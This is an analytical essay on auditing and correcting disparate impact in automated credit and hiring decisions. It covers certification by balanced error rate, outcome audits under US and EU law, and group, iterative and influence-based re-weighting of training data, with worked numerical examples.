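In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) had already proposed testing the data instead of examining the decision process. They argue that a company may be unable to disclose its process, and that even an open process may be hard to explain in court. If nobody can tell from applicants' features whether they are men or women, a decision based on those features can't favour men by much.

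They define disparate impact with the 80% rule. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace the rule to Californian guidelines of 1972 and federal guidelines on employee selection of 1978, and note that its legal and statistical relevance is disputed. Feldman and colleagues write X for the protected attribute, Y for the features and C for the decision. In the notation used here, A is the protected attribute, X the features and Ŷ the decision. With a for men and b for women, a process has disparate impact when

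$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)} \le 0.8$$

This is not automatically illegal, because an employer can argue that its practice is a business necessity.

The test also needs a measure of how well someone could guess A from X. The ordinary error rate is misleading here. If 90 per cent of applicants are men, someone who always guesses "man" is wrong only 10 per cent of the time without having learned anything from the features. The balanced error rate (BER) of a guessing rule f averages the error rates of the two groups:

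$$\text{BER}(f) = \frac{P(f(X)=b \mid A=a) + P(f(X)=a \mid A=b)}{2}$$

Someone who always guesses "man" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, which gives a balanced error rate (BER) of 0.5, the same as guessing by coin toss. A perfect guesser has a BER of 0.

Let β be the share of women that the process selects. The paper's central theorem states that a dataset allows disparate impact if and only if someone can predict A from X with a balanced error rate of at most

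$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

One half of the proof uses the decision itself to guess a person's sex. Suppose a lender approves 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men. The ratio of these rates is 0.6, so the lender fails the 80% rule. If we guess that everyone it approved is a man and everyone it refused is a woman, we are wrong about the 50 per cent of men it refused and the 30 per cent of women it approved, so the BER is (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.5 − 0.30/8 = 0.4625, so the disparate impact makes it possible to predict sex from the lender's decisions.

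The threshold is the balanced error rate (BER) of guessing that approved applicants are men and rejected applicants are women, when women's approval rate is exactly 0.8 times men's. If 30 per cent of women are approved, then 37.5 per cent of men are. The guess is wrong for the 30 per cent of women who are approved and the 62.5 per cent of men who are rejected, so the BER is (0.30 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.4625. If the ratio is lower and women's approval rate stays the same, more men are approved and the error falls. The proof also covers the converse. If the features predict sex well enough, a lender could approve everyone predicted to be a man, and that rule would have disparate impact.

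To certify a dataset, an auditor trains the best guesser available. If its error stays above the threshold, the dataset passes. The auditor never sees the lender's algorithm, so they have to trust that it doesn't use A directly. The result also depends on the guesser, since a weak one can miss a pattern that the lender's model would find.

The bound weakens as β approaches zero, as these invented figures show.

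| Women approved (β) | Men approved | Ratio | BER of the guess | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.4625 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.49625 |

The ratio is equally bad in both rows, but in the second the guess is barely better than a coin toss, and an auditor would need a lot of data to notice. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β.

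By the same arithmetic, the certificate covers only classifiers that select at least the share β of the protected group, although the paper presents it as covering any classifier. Suppose the best guesser has an error of 0.48. With β at 30 per cent, the dataset passes because 0.48 is above the threshold of 0.4625. The lender could then use the same features for a more exclusive loan and approve 3 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men. That fails the 80% rule, yet guessing an applicant's sex from these decisions would have an error of 0.49, which is consistent with the certificate.

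A company whose data fail certification can repair the features. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 and men's average 400. The repair moves each score to the same percentile of a common distribution with an average of 475. A man whose 500 put him in the 95th percentile of men gets 625, and so does a woman whose 750 put her in the 95th percentile of women. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals anyone's sex. The method repairs each feature separately, so a combination of repaired features might still reveal it. The company also has to know each new applicant's sex to repair their data.

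A full repair reduces the usefulness of some datasets much more than others. Feldman and colleagues measure usefulness as 1 minus the balanced error in predicting the label. On the Adult data, repaired for sex, usefulness fell from about 74 to 72 per cent. On German Credit, repaired for age, it fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A company can instead repair its data partially, giving up some fairness for accuracy.

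### What the certificate means for re-weighting

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver cite a paper by Feldman and colleagues as evidence that legal stakeholders increasingly require interpretability, but the paper does not support that claim. Feldman and colleagues write that they certify outcomes "and not the process by which they were reached", an approach they say follows legal precedent and lets companies keep sensitive algorithms proprietary. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also cite the paper for the view that legislators find pre-processing easier to understand, but the paper does not test this.

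Feldman and colleagues say that a legal finding of disparate impact depends on an explicit description of the process, which is harder to give when a computer makes the decision. They therefore designed a test that doesn't need interpretable methods, though someone else could see the same difficulty as a reason to prefer those methods.

Their certificate can't certify a re-weighted model either, because it depends on whether the features predict A, and re-weighting doesn't change the features. The lender in the first section could have produced its new model by re-weighting. The old model approved 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, so guessing sex from its decisions gives a BER of 0.40. The new one approves 55 and 60 per cent, which passes the 80% rule. With β at 0.55, the certificate's threshold is about 0.431. Anyone can still run the old model on the same applicants and guess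 their sex with an error of 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the dataset fails certification even though the new model passes the 80% rule.

An auditor could include the weights in the test. Extra weight on approved women might make the men and women in the training data look more alike. But new applicants have no weights, and the law concerns the lender's decisions about them.

An audit of outcomes avoids this problem because it examines the model's decisions. The simplest kind compares approval rates. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a more demanding audit based on the three steps of a typical US disparate-impact case. The first step is evidence that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The organisation can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even if that defence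 succeeds, the practice is unlawful when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Their test is for the third step. An analyst uses part of the data to find an alternative algorithm, then uses the rest to check whether it is fairer by more than chance would explain, without being less accurate. The analyst repeats this with different random splits and reports the median result, which makes it harder to manipulate the outcome by choosing a favourable split. Auerbach and colleagues tried the test on an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a programme of intensive care management, and found that it could have been much fairer without losing accuracy.

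Almost any method, including re-weighting, can produce the alternative algorithm. Someone suing a lender could re-weight the lender's data, train a new model and show that it does better on both counts. Nobody would have to explain the weights, because the comparison depends only on the results. In practice, the test is difficult because it needs true outcomes, which a lender lacks for the people it refused.

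American complainants may still need to know how a decision was made. Kirat and colleagues note that US law, unlike European law, requires them to identify the specific rule or practice that causes the disparity. This is hard if the company can't or won't say how its model works.

### Checking the procedure, and making checks compulsory

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Outsiders often can't tell from the code how a program will behave, and the code doesn't prove which program an organisation actually ran. They propose a different check, in which the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment before it makes any decisions. The commitment fixes the organisation's rules without revealing them. Later, the organisation can give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that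 those rules produced a particular decision and reveals nothing else.

SAS could in principle have given each Houston teacher such a proof while keeping its code secret. That would have ruled out secret changes to the program, but not a mistyped test score or a bug in the sealed program, and the Houston judge was worried about both. A lender could also commit to its weighting rule before training, which would make it hard to try hundreds of weightings and then make up a rationale for whichever gave the best figures.

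New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits of the outcomes of automated tools that substantially assist employers in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum score, so publishing a ratio of 0.6 between two groups' results does not in itself require an employer to stop using the tool.

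For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law requires. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) criticised the city agency in charge. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies.

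The AI Act relies on conformity assessment, which checks the process as well as the product. Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must verify that its quality management, technical documentation and development process meet the Act's requirements. The assessment would cover a weighting method described in the documentation. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body, and signs a declaration that the system conforms. This duty starts in December 2027, along with the provider's other duties. A refused applicant who is told that the lender's system passed will therefore learn only that the lender judged its own system to be compliant.

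### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a technical explanation alone is not enough for a refused applicant, and calls for "justifiable" AI. The argument relies on an old philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge is expected to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired during the case. The judge also can't simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

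Explanation software usually reports something else, such as that an applicant's age contributed 40 per cent to her refusal. Developers use figures like this to find bugs. In studies that Górski cites, lawyers saw which passages of a text had most influenced an AI's classification but were unsure how to interpret them. Górski adds that an applicant could not work out what to do next even from the full source code and training data. She should instead get the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

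The legal basis for this is the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The GDPR's wording is narrower, covering decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the directive should also cover an applicant whose loan officer looked at the score but made the decision personally. Górski concludes that, because of the directive, Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring.

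Górski is probably right that applicants need reasons more than percentages. But a bank can write a sensible justification that has little to do with why its model refused someone. Something similar may have happened in *Loomis*, where the sentencing judge's independent reasons were enough to uphold the sentence and nobody found out what the score had measured. The CJEU's standard for credit decisions is stricter, because it requires the procedure and principles "actually applied". The justification therefore has to match what the model did, and someone has to understand the model well enough to check.

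### What each side can answer

People who favour explanation can reply that a certificate gives a refused person nothing to contest. Suppose a clerk types one woman's debts as 45,000 euros instead of 4,500, and the lender refuses her. The model might pass every audit, because one error among thousands of applications won't move the approval rates. She can get the mistake fixed only if she learns that her debts were the reason. The Houston teachers worried about such errors, which no test of average results would have found.

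Supporters of certification can reply that an explanation may be completely faithful and still not reveal a pattern across a group. If Loomis had confirmed all 21 answers and received the formula, he would have understood his own score but still not known whether COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. ProPublica found that pattern without the formula, by comparing the scores of about 10,000 people in Florida with what they did later, though Northpointe disputes the finding.

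Both replies are correct, because an explanation helps someone contest a decision and an audit tests a model. The weights on training data need a further check. An auditor can measure their effect without seeing them, but that doesn't show whether the lender calculated them by the rule it described. To check that, an authority has to be able to recompute them, as the Houston teachers wanted to do with their scores. Four counts are enough to recompute group weights. Instance-level weights are more like the Houston scores because each depends on other people's records, so recomputing even one may require the whole training set.

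## How does group re-weighting work, and how much does a weight explain?

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) calculate group weights by comparing how often each combination of protected attribute and label occurs in the training data with how often it would occur if the attribute and label were independent.

### From four counts to four weights

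If sex and approval were independent, the share of records belonging to approved women would equal the share of women multiplied by the share of approvals. The weight is this expected share divided by the actual one:

$$w_{ay} = \frac{n_a}{n}\cdot\frac{n_y}{n} \Big/ \frac{n_{ay}}{n} = \frac{n_a\, n_y}{n\, n_{ay}}$$

Here n is the number of records, n_a the number from group a, n_y the number with label y, and n_ay the number with both.

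Suppose a sample of 100 of the lender's past cases includes 60 men and 40 women. The officers approved 36 of the men and 12 of the women, for an overall approval rate of 48 per cent. If sex had made no difference, they would have approved 48 per cent of each group, or 28.8 men and 19.2 women.

| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 36 | 28.8 | 0.80 |
| Refused men | 24 | 31.2 | 1.30 |
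| Approved women | 12 | 19.2 | 1.60 |
| Refused women | 28 | 20.8 | 0.74 |

Multiplying each weight by its count gives the expected count. The weighted data contain 28.8 approvals among 60 men and 19.2 among 40 women, a rate of 48 per cent for each group. This works for any set of counts, because the weighted approval rate in group a is P(A=a)P(Y=1) divided by P(A=a), which equals the overall rate, P(Y=1). Re-weighting doesn't change the overall rate, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to preserve because a bank can make only a limited number of loans.

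The weight also equals P(Y=y) / P(Y=y | A=a). The officers approved 48 per cent of everyone but only 30 per cent of women, so each approved woman gets a weight of 48 / 30 = 1.6. If case 212 is one of the twelve approved women, that sentence is a complete answer to the auditor's question about its weight.

Kamiran and Calders also tested "massaging", a method that changes labels. In this sample, the lender would have to relabel eight refused women as approved and eight approved men as refused. Jiang and Nachum (2020) warn in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that changing labels or features may have legal implications as a form of training on falsified data, a risk that re-weighting avoids.

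A third option is to draw a new dataset at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights. Kamiran and Calders treat this as a separate method, but *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, calls it reweighing too, so an auditor would have to ask which method the lender used. With random drawing, case 212 appears 1.6 times on average but has about a one in five chance of not appearing at all.

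### Why the weights are easy to check

Anyone with the four counts can recompute the weights on a calculator. The method has no settings to tune and doesn't involve a model, so the weights are the same whether the lender then trains a logistic regression or a neural network. Open-source code is available, for instance in the fairness toolkit AIF360.

*Orange Fairness* (Mervič, 2023) demonstrates the method on the COMPAS data using Orange, a program in which users build an analysis from visual blocks. The weights appear as an extra column in the data table. A chart shows that the weights below 1 went to African-American defendants who were re-arrested and to white defendants who were not. After re-weighting, the measured bias in the data was close to zero. The arithmetic guarantees that result, so the result confirms that the software works but not that a model trained on the data would be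 fair.

Even weights this simple can be explained wrongly. Mervič writes that white defendants without a re-arrest got a low weight because there were more of them than African-American defendants without one. But the formula compares each group's count with the count expected if group and outcome were independent, not with the other group's count. If the lender had ten times as many cases from men, with the same approval rates, refused men would outnumber refused women by 240 to 28, but the weight for refused men would still be above 1.

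The same change would raise the weight of an approved woman from 1.6 to about 1.94, even though the women's records had not changed. A group weight depends on the whole dataset, so the lender has to keep the counts from the day it trained the model if it wants to justify the weight later.

### What the weights leave out

As with case 212, a weight can't explain why a new applicant was refused. Under group re-weighting, even the women in the training data all get the same weight if they share a label.

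Suppose the lender used repayment as its label, with the same counts, and a clerk wrongly recorded a woman who had defaulted as having repaid. She and a woman who did repay both get a weight of 1.6, because the formula depends only on sex and label. Re-weighting therefore makes the false record count 60 per cent more.

Re-weighting treats everyone in a cell alike, which probably reduces its performance somewhat. Kamiran and Calders compared it with preferential sampling, which duplicates or removes the records closest to the line between approval and refusal. On the Adult data, with a decision tree that could use sex, preferential sampling cut the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. Re-weighting also reduced the gap, but with a worse overall trade-off between accuracy and the gap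 than preferential sampling or massaging. The better methods are harder to explain, because the lender must first train a model to rank the records and then say why it duplicated one woman's record and not another's.

The weights also don't show how the retrained model uses proxies, the columns that carry information about sex. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on unweighted data with and without the sex column. On the Adult dataset, removing sex left the gap practically unchanged (16.5 points with it and 16.7 without). On Dutch census data, removing it roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 to 17.9 points. How much the proxies matter therefore varies a lot between datasets, and it can't be inferred from the four counts.

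If the lender's model can't use sex as an input, re-weighting has to work through other columns that correlate with sex. For example, if many of the approved women worked part-time, the retrained model may penalise part-time work less. That would also help men who work part-time, but not women who work full-time. Someone has to examine the model to find out whether this happened.

### Why the gap may stay open

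Both groups have an approval rate of 48 per cent in the weighted data, but new applicants have no weights. Giving approved women extra weight also makes their incomes count for more, so the women in the weighted data look richer than the women who apply. A model can therefore match the equal rates in training and still approve fewer women in practice.

In one special case, the change in the model can be calculated exactly from the weights. Ionescu and colleagues show that when a logistic regression has the protected attribute among its inputs, re-weighting multiplies each group's odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) by the ratio of the group's two weights. In the lender's sample, this ratio is 1.6 / 0.74, or about 2.15, for women and about 0.62 for men. A woman's predicted chance of 40 per cent rises to 59 per cent, and a man's predicted chance of 60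 per cent falls to 48 per cent. If the lender approves everyone above 50 per cent, both decisions change.

This holds only in large samples, when the model has the right form and no penalty on large parameters. It also requires the lender to use sex when deciding, which anti-discrimination law may not allow. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when the model must rely on proxies.

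In their simulations, re-weighting fell well short of closing the gap even in this favourable case. They generated datasets of 10,000 people in six scenarios, repeated each scenario 3,000 times, and trained six kinds of classifier with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights. The condition to be predicted was present in about 10 per cent of one group and in 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent of the other. With logistic regression, re-weighting roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when the second group had the higher rate.

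This seems to happen because the weights correct for the difference between the groups' overall rates, which was smaller than the difference the model had learned. In the 13.5 per cent scenario, a member of the higher-risk group had about twice the odds of an otherwise identical member of the other group, but the odds calculated from the overall rates differed by a factor of only 1.4. Re-weighting cancels that factor and leaves another of about 1.4 in the model.

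The size of a group affects how much re-weighting harms it. The weights pull both groups' rates towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's own rate. Re-weighting led the model to miss 20 more cases per 10,000 members of the higher-risk group when that group was the majority, and 82 more when it was a minority.

All six classifiers received the same weights, but the effects differed. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of a minority's true cases that the classifier missed.

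| | Minority has the condition more often | Minority has the condition less often |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with L2 penalty | +6.2 | −11.5 |
| Neural network | +5.8 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | −5.4 |

Re-weighting failed most clearly with the decision tree. Before re-weighting, the shares of cases it missed in the two groups differed by only 0.3 points when the minority had the higher rate. Afterward, they differed by 4.3 points in the opposite direction. An auditor who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong with them.

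These are simulations with default settings and a single decision threshold, and the other features were unrelated to group membership, whereas in real data they usually are related. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report a more favourable result from their benchmark on synthetic data, where re-weighting gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness of the three pre-processing methods they compared. Changing the strength of the privacy protection barely affected how the methods compared. The two studies are compatible, since a predictable improvement can still leave half the gap.

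Another problem is that the effect of re-weighting can fade as a neural network trains. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that re-weighting affects large networks less than small ones. The paper studies a setting where re-weighting still matters, in which the developer retrains only the network's last layer and has more examples than parameters.

Stopping training early is another way to keep the effect of re-weighting, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models that early phase mathematically. The stopping point is therefore part of the explanation an auditor needs, because two lenders could use the same data and the same four weights but treat women differently if they stopped training at different times.

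### Weights learned during training

If fixed weights leave a gap, a lender can measure it, adjust the weights and train again. Jiang and Nachum's method does this repeatedly. It gives each group a coefficient λ, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Measure how far the model's approval rate for the group is from the overall rate.
2. Subtract this difference, multiplied by a step size, from λ.
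3. Set the weight of the group's approved members to e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and that of its refused members to 1 / (1 + e^λ).
4. Retrain the model with the new weights.

Suppose the first model approves 30 per cent of women and 48 per cent of all applicants. The difference is −0.18, so with a step size of 1, λ becomes 0.18. Approved women now get a weight of 0.545 and refused women 0.455. The lender retrains, finds a smaller gap and raises λ again. Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds in their experiments.

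With two groups, the result is still four weights, and all approved women still share one of them. But the four counts no longer determine the weights. To recompute them, an outsider needs the full training data, the learning algorithm, the step size, the number of rounds and the random seed, if the algorithm uses one. The lender can no longer explain the weight of case 212 by dividing 48 by 30, and has to say instead that this was the weight when the rounds ended.

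Jiang and Nachum offer a deeper reason for their weights than Kamiran and Calders do. They assume that fair labels exist but nobody has recorded them, and that the officers' decisions are as close to those labels as they can be with a given amount of bias. If so, training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, apart from a change in the mix of applicants. They tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by picking 20 per cent of the training images at random and labelling them all "2". An ordinary classifier trained on these labels got 88.2 per cent of the test images right, theirs got 97.0 per cent, and one trained on the correct labels got 97.9 per cent.

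The MNIST result also qualifies the point about the clerk's error, because it shows that weights can undo a systematic bias without distinguishing true records from false ones. Reducing the weight of everything labelled "2" lets the evidence in the images outweigh the bad labels. But Jiang and Nachum knew that about 10 per cent of the digits really were twos, and set the method to aim for that rate. A lender doesn't know what percentage of women unbiased officers would have approved. If it aims for demographic parity, it assumes that percentage is the same as for men.

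On five fairness benchmarks, their method came closer to demographic parity than either post-processing or training with a fairness constraint. On Adult, the violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. The method did less well on some other criteria. On German Credit, for example, the violation of equalized odds fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. The comparison didn't include Kamiran and Calders's weights, so it doesn't show whether 100 rounds of retraining achieve more than weights calculated from four counts.

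Adaptive sensitive reweighting, a method from 2018, likewise assumes that unbiased labels lie behind the recorded ones. It estimates how far the recorded labels differ from them and adjusts the weights over several rounds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adaptive Sensitive Reweighting* lists careful tuning among the method's requirements, because settings that suit one dataset may not suit another. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver object that, in iterative schemes generally, the weights depend on the model, the process adds uncertainty, and repeated retraining may take too much computation for large models. They consider such schemes closer to in-processing. Dependence on the model seems the most serious problem for anyone who has to defend the weights, since a lender that switches from a decision tree to a neural network gets new weights from the same records.

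### Does re-weighting match ideas of compensation?

Some researchers argue that re-weighting is easy to understand because it fits people's ideas of justice, whether or not they can recompute the numbers. In *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, Souverain and Égré (2024) present FairDream, a software package that lets people without technical training detect and correct gaps between groups. They write that re-weighting "generally matches the intuition of lay users regarding compensatory justice". For example, if a model used to treat young applicants worse, training can compensate by counting an error about a young applicant three times as much as one about an older applicant.

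The paper supports this claim with a 1990 text on justice and reports no user study testing it on lay people. The paper's own experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim.

Souverain and Égré predicted high incomes from the Adult data and used FairDream to try to narrow the gap in favourable predictions between two age groups. The software tested several weightings and selected one that gave each error a weight of 0.8 for people aged 17 to 29 and 0.1 for people aged 29 to 37.

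| | Aged 17–29, before | Aged 17–29, after | Aged 29–37, before | Aged 29–37, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 12% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 3% | 20% | 4% |

The user had asked for something close to demographic parity and got something close to equalized odds. FairDream gives extra weight to every error about a young person, including wrongly predicting a high income, so the model becomes more accurate about the young without predicting high incomes for them much more often. Kamiran and Calders's method instead raises the weight of approved women and lowers that of refused women. A lay user who thinks of both methods as compensation would expect the same result from each. Souverain and Égré acknowledge that someone who sees only FairDream's menus "could easily misinterpret" the correction.

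The percentages may be unreliable because the paper's counts conflict. The results list 2,400 high earners among 3,666 people aged 29 to 37, but elsewhere the paper counts only 2,393 among all 9,914 people in the dataset. The weights are also hard to reproduce. The printed formula makes a group's weight proportional to its distance from the best-treated group, so that group should have a weight of 0, but the paper reports 0.1. The code presumably contains a step that the formula omits.

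"Compensation" is also a questionable description of re-weighting. A woman whom the officers wrongly refused gets nothing when the lender re-weights her record, and under Kamiran and Calders's formula her record even counts for less. Any benefit goes to future applicants. Researchers could test whether lay people understand the effect of re-weighting by showing them FairDream's two weights, asking them to guess the new rates of favourable predictions, and counting how many come close to 16 and 59 per cent.

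## How do influence-based methods choose weights?

Influence-based methods weight each record by its effect on the trained model, whereas group re-weighting gives every approved woman in the lender's data the same weight. The direct way to find a record's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and measure the approval gap again, which means 10,000 retrainings for 10,000 records. An influence function estimates all these effects from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

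### Deriving the influence function

The derivation uses two ideas from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists a slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. If the average loss is a landscape, training moves toward its lowest point, where every slope is zero. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves, so it measures how sharply the ground curves. A small push can move the lowest point of a wide, flat valley much farther than that of a narrow one.

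Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it.

1. At the lowest point the slopes are zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training minimises R(θ) + εℓ(z; θ), and the new lowest point θ̂_ε satisfies ∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂_ε) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H times the rate at which the lowest point moves, and the second becomes ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).
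4. Solve for the rate of movement:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that into how far the parameters move. The sign is negative because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n.

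The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks usually don't. Researchers often avoid this problem by calculating influence only for a network's last layer.

The mean of four numbers illustrates the formula and its error. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is also the value of θ that minimises the average of (z − θ)². At θ = 4, the slope of the loss for the number 10 is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12, and the Hessian is 2, so the influence of 10 is 12 / 2 = 6. To estimate the effect of deleting 10, we multiply its influence by −1/4, which gives a change of −1.5 and a predicted mean of 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, a change of −2.

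The formula extends a straight line from the starting point, but the true path is curved. The smaller the change in weight, the less this matters:

| New weight of the number 10 | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.154 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.857 |
| 0 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

In a dataset of 10,000 numbers, the error from deleting one would usually be negligible. Deleting many is riskier because the formula adds up their separate effects. For 10 and 3 together, it predicts a change of −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, but the true change is −2.5. Deleting 3 raises the mean of the full list but lowers it once 10 is gone. The next section covers how large such errors become in real models.

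### From parameters to a fairness gap

The lender wants to know about the approval gap, not the parameters. If f(θ) is any smooth quantity that depends on the model, the chain rule gives the effect on f of adding weight to z:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang mostly used the loss on one test case as f. A fairness method instead uses a gap between groups on a reference set, the held-out data on which the lender measures fairness while choosing weights.

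An approval gap isn't smooth, however. A small change in the parameters affects no decisions unless it moves someone's score across the threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore replace the gap with a stand-in that has a useful slope. For demographic parity, they usually use the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This stand-in can be far from the real gap. If a model gives every man a 55 per cent chance of repaying and every woman 45 per cent, the stand-in is 10 points. But a lender that approves everyone above 50 per cent would approve all the men and none of the women, a gap of 100 points.

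The formula requires data on people's sex only for the reference set. A training record's score depends on its features and label, so two approved women can get different weights, and an old loan to a man can lose weight because reducing its weight narrows the gap. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses this property to train fairer models when only the held-out data include the protected attribute.

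Sign conventions for influence scores also differ between papers. Some scores measure the effect of adding weight to a record and others the effect of removing weight, so the same record can have a positive score in one paper and a negative score in another. An auditor reading a lender's scores would have to check which convention the lender used.

### Weights from a linear programme

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, turn the scores into weights with a linear programme, which finds the cheapest way to satisfy a set of linear constraints. Let r_i be the share of its weight that record i loses, so that its new weight is 1 − r_i. Let F_i be the estimated effect of deleting the record on the stand-in gap, and U_i the estimated effect on the loss in the reference set. The programme is

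$$\min \sum_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i F_i = -\text{gap}, \quad \sum_i r_i U_i \le 0, \quad 0 \le r_i \le 1$$

The method removes the least weight needed to close the estimated gap without increasing the estimated loss. The lender then retrains the model with the new weights.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the gap is 4 points.

| | Effect of deletion on the gap | Effect of deletion on the loss | New weight |
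|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | −3 | +1 | 0.2 |
| Record 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Record 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Deleting record 1 and halving the weight of record 2 would close the gap while removing the least total weight, but it would raise the loss by 0.5. Cutting the weight of both records by 80 per cent also closes the gap (0.8 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4) and leaves the loss unchanged.

Record 3 keeps its full weight, although deleting it would improve both measures, because the programme found a solution with a lower objective value that leaves the record's weight unchanged. A weight of 1 therefore doesn't show that a record is harmless, and a record's weight can change when the lender adds another record to the data.

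Apart from the limits on each weight, the linear programme has two constraints, so it has a best solution with at most two weights strictly between 0 and 1. In Li and Liu's split of the Adult data, which has 22,622 training records, nearly all the weights would be 0 or 1. This probably explains why Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver write that the method assigns individual weights in theory but "works as a sampling method" in practice.

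Li and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, some reduction of weights narrows the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss. If the training records are varied enough, the lender can move the parameters in any direction by changing weights. As long as the gap and the loss don't depend on exactly the same direction, one of those moves narrows the gap without raising the loss. Lowering weights is enough because lowering all of them equally doesn't change the model, so only the differences between them matter. They don't prove that the gap will close. If the first programme has no solution, a second one narrows the estimated gap as far as possible while removing no more than a set share of the total weight.

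The theorem is about estimates, and Li and Liu acknowledge that these contain errors, both because the stand-in differs from the real gap and because the estimates get worse as more records lose weight. They compensate with two extra settings, which they tune by trial on the reference set. For demographic parity on Adult with logistic regression, their chosen settings required the programme to close at least 20 per cent of the estimated gap and achieve at least 30 per cent of the largest possible estimated cut in the loss. If the lender used this method, it would also have to explain its percentages, and the only reason it could give is that they worked best on its reference set.

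Li and Liu tested the method on German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and a dataset about crime in US communities. In most cases, fairness improved while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a few, accuracy fell a little. The calculation is also quick, at least for simple models. Li (2023), in a plain-language summary with the same title, reports that solving the programme takes a few seconds for more than 30,000 records.

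"No utility cost" describes some fairness goals better than others. In the Adult dataset, 31.2 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women have the high-income label, so even a perfect model would miss demographic parity by about 20 points, and closing that gap must lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues reran Li and Liu's method on the same four datasets. Accuracy fell on all four, by between 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points, when they aimed for demographic parity, but never by more than 0.3 points when they aimed for equal false positive rates.

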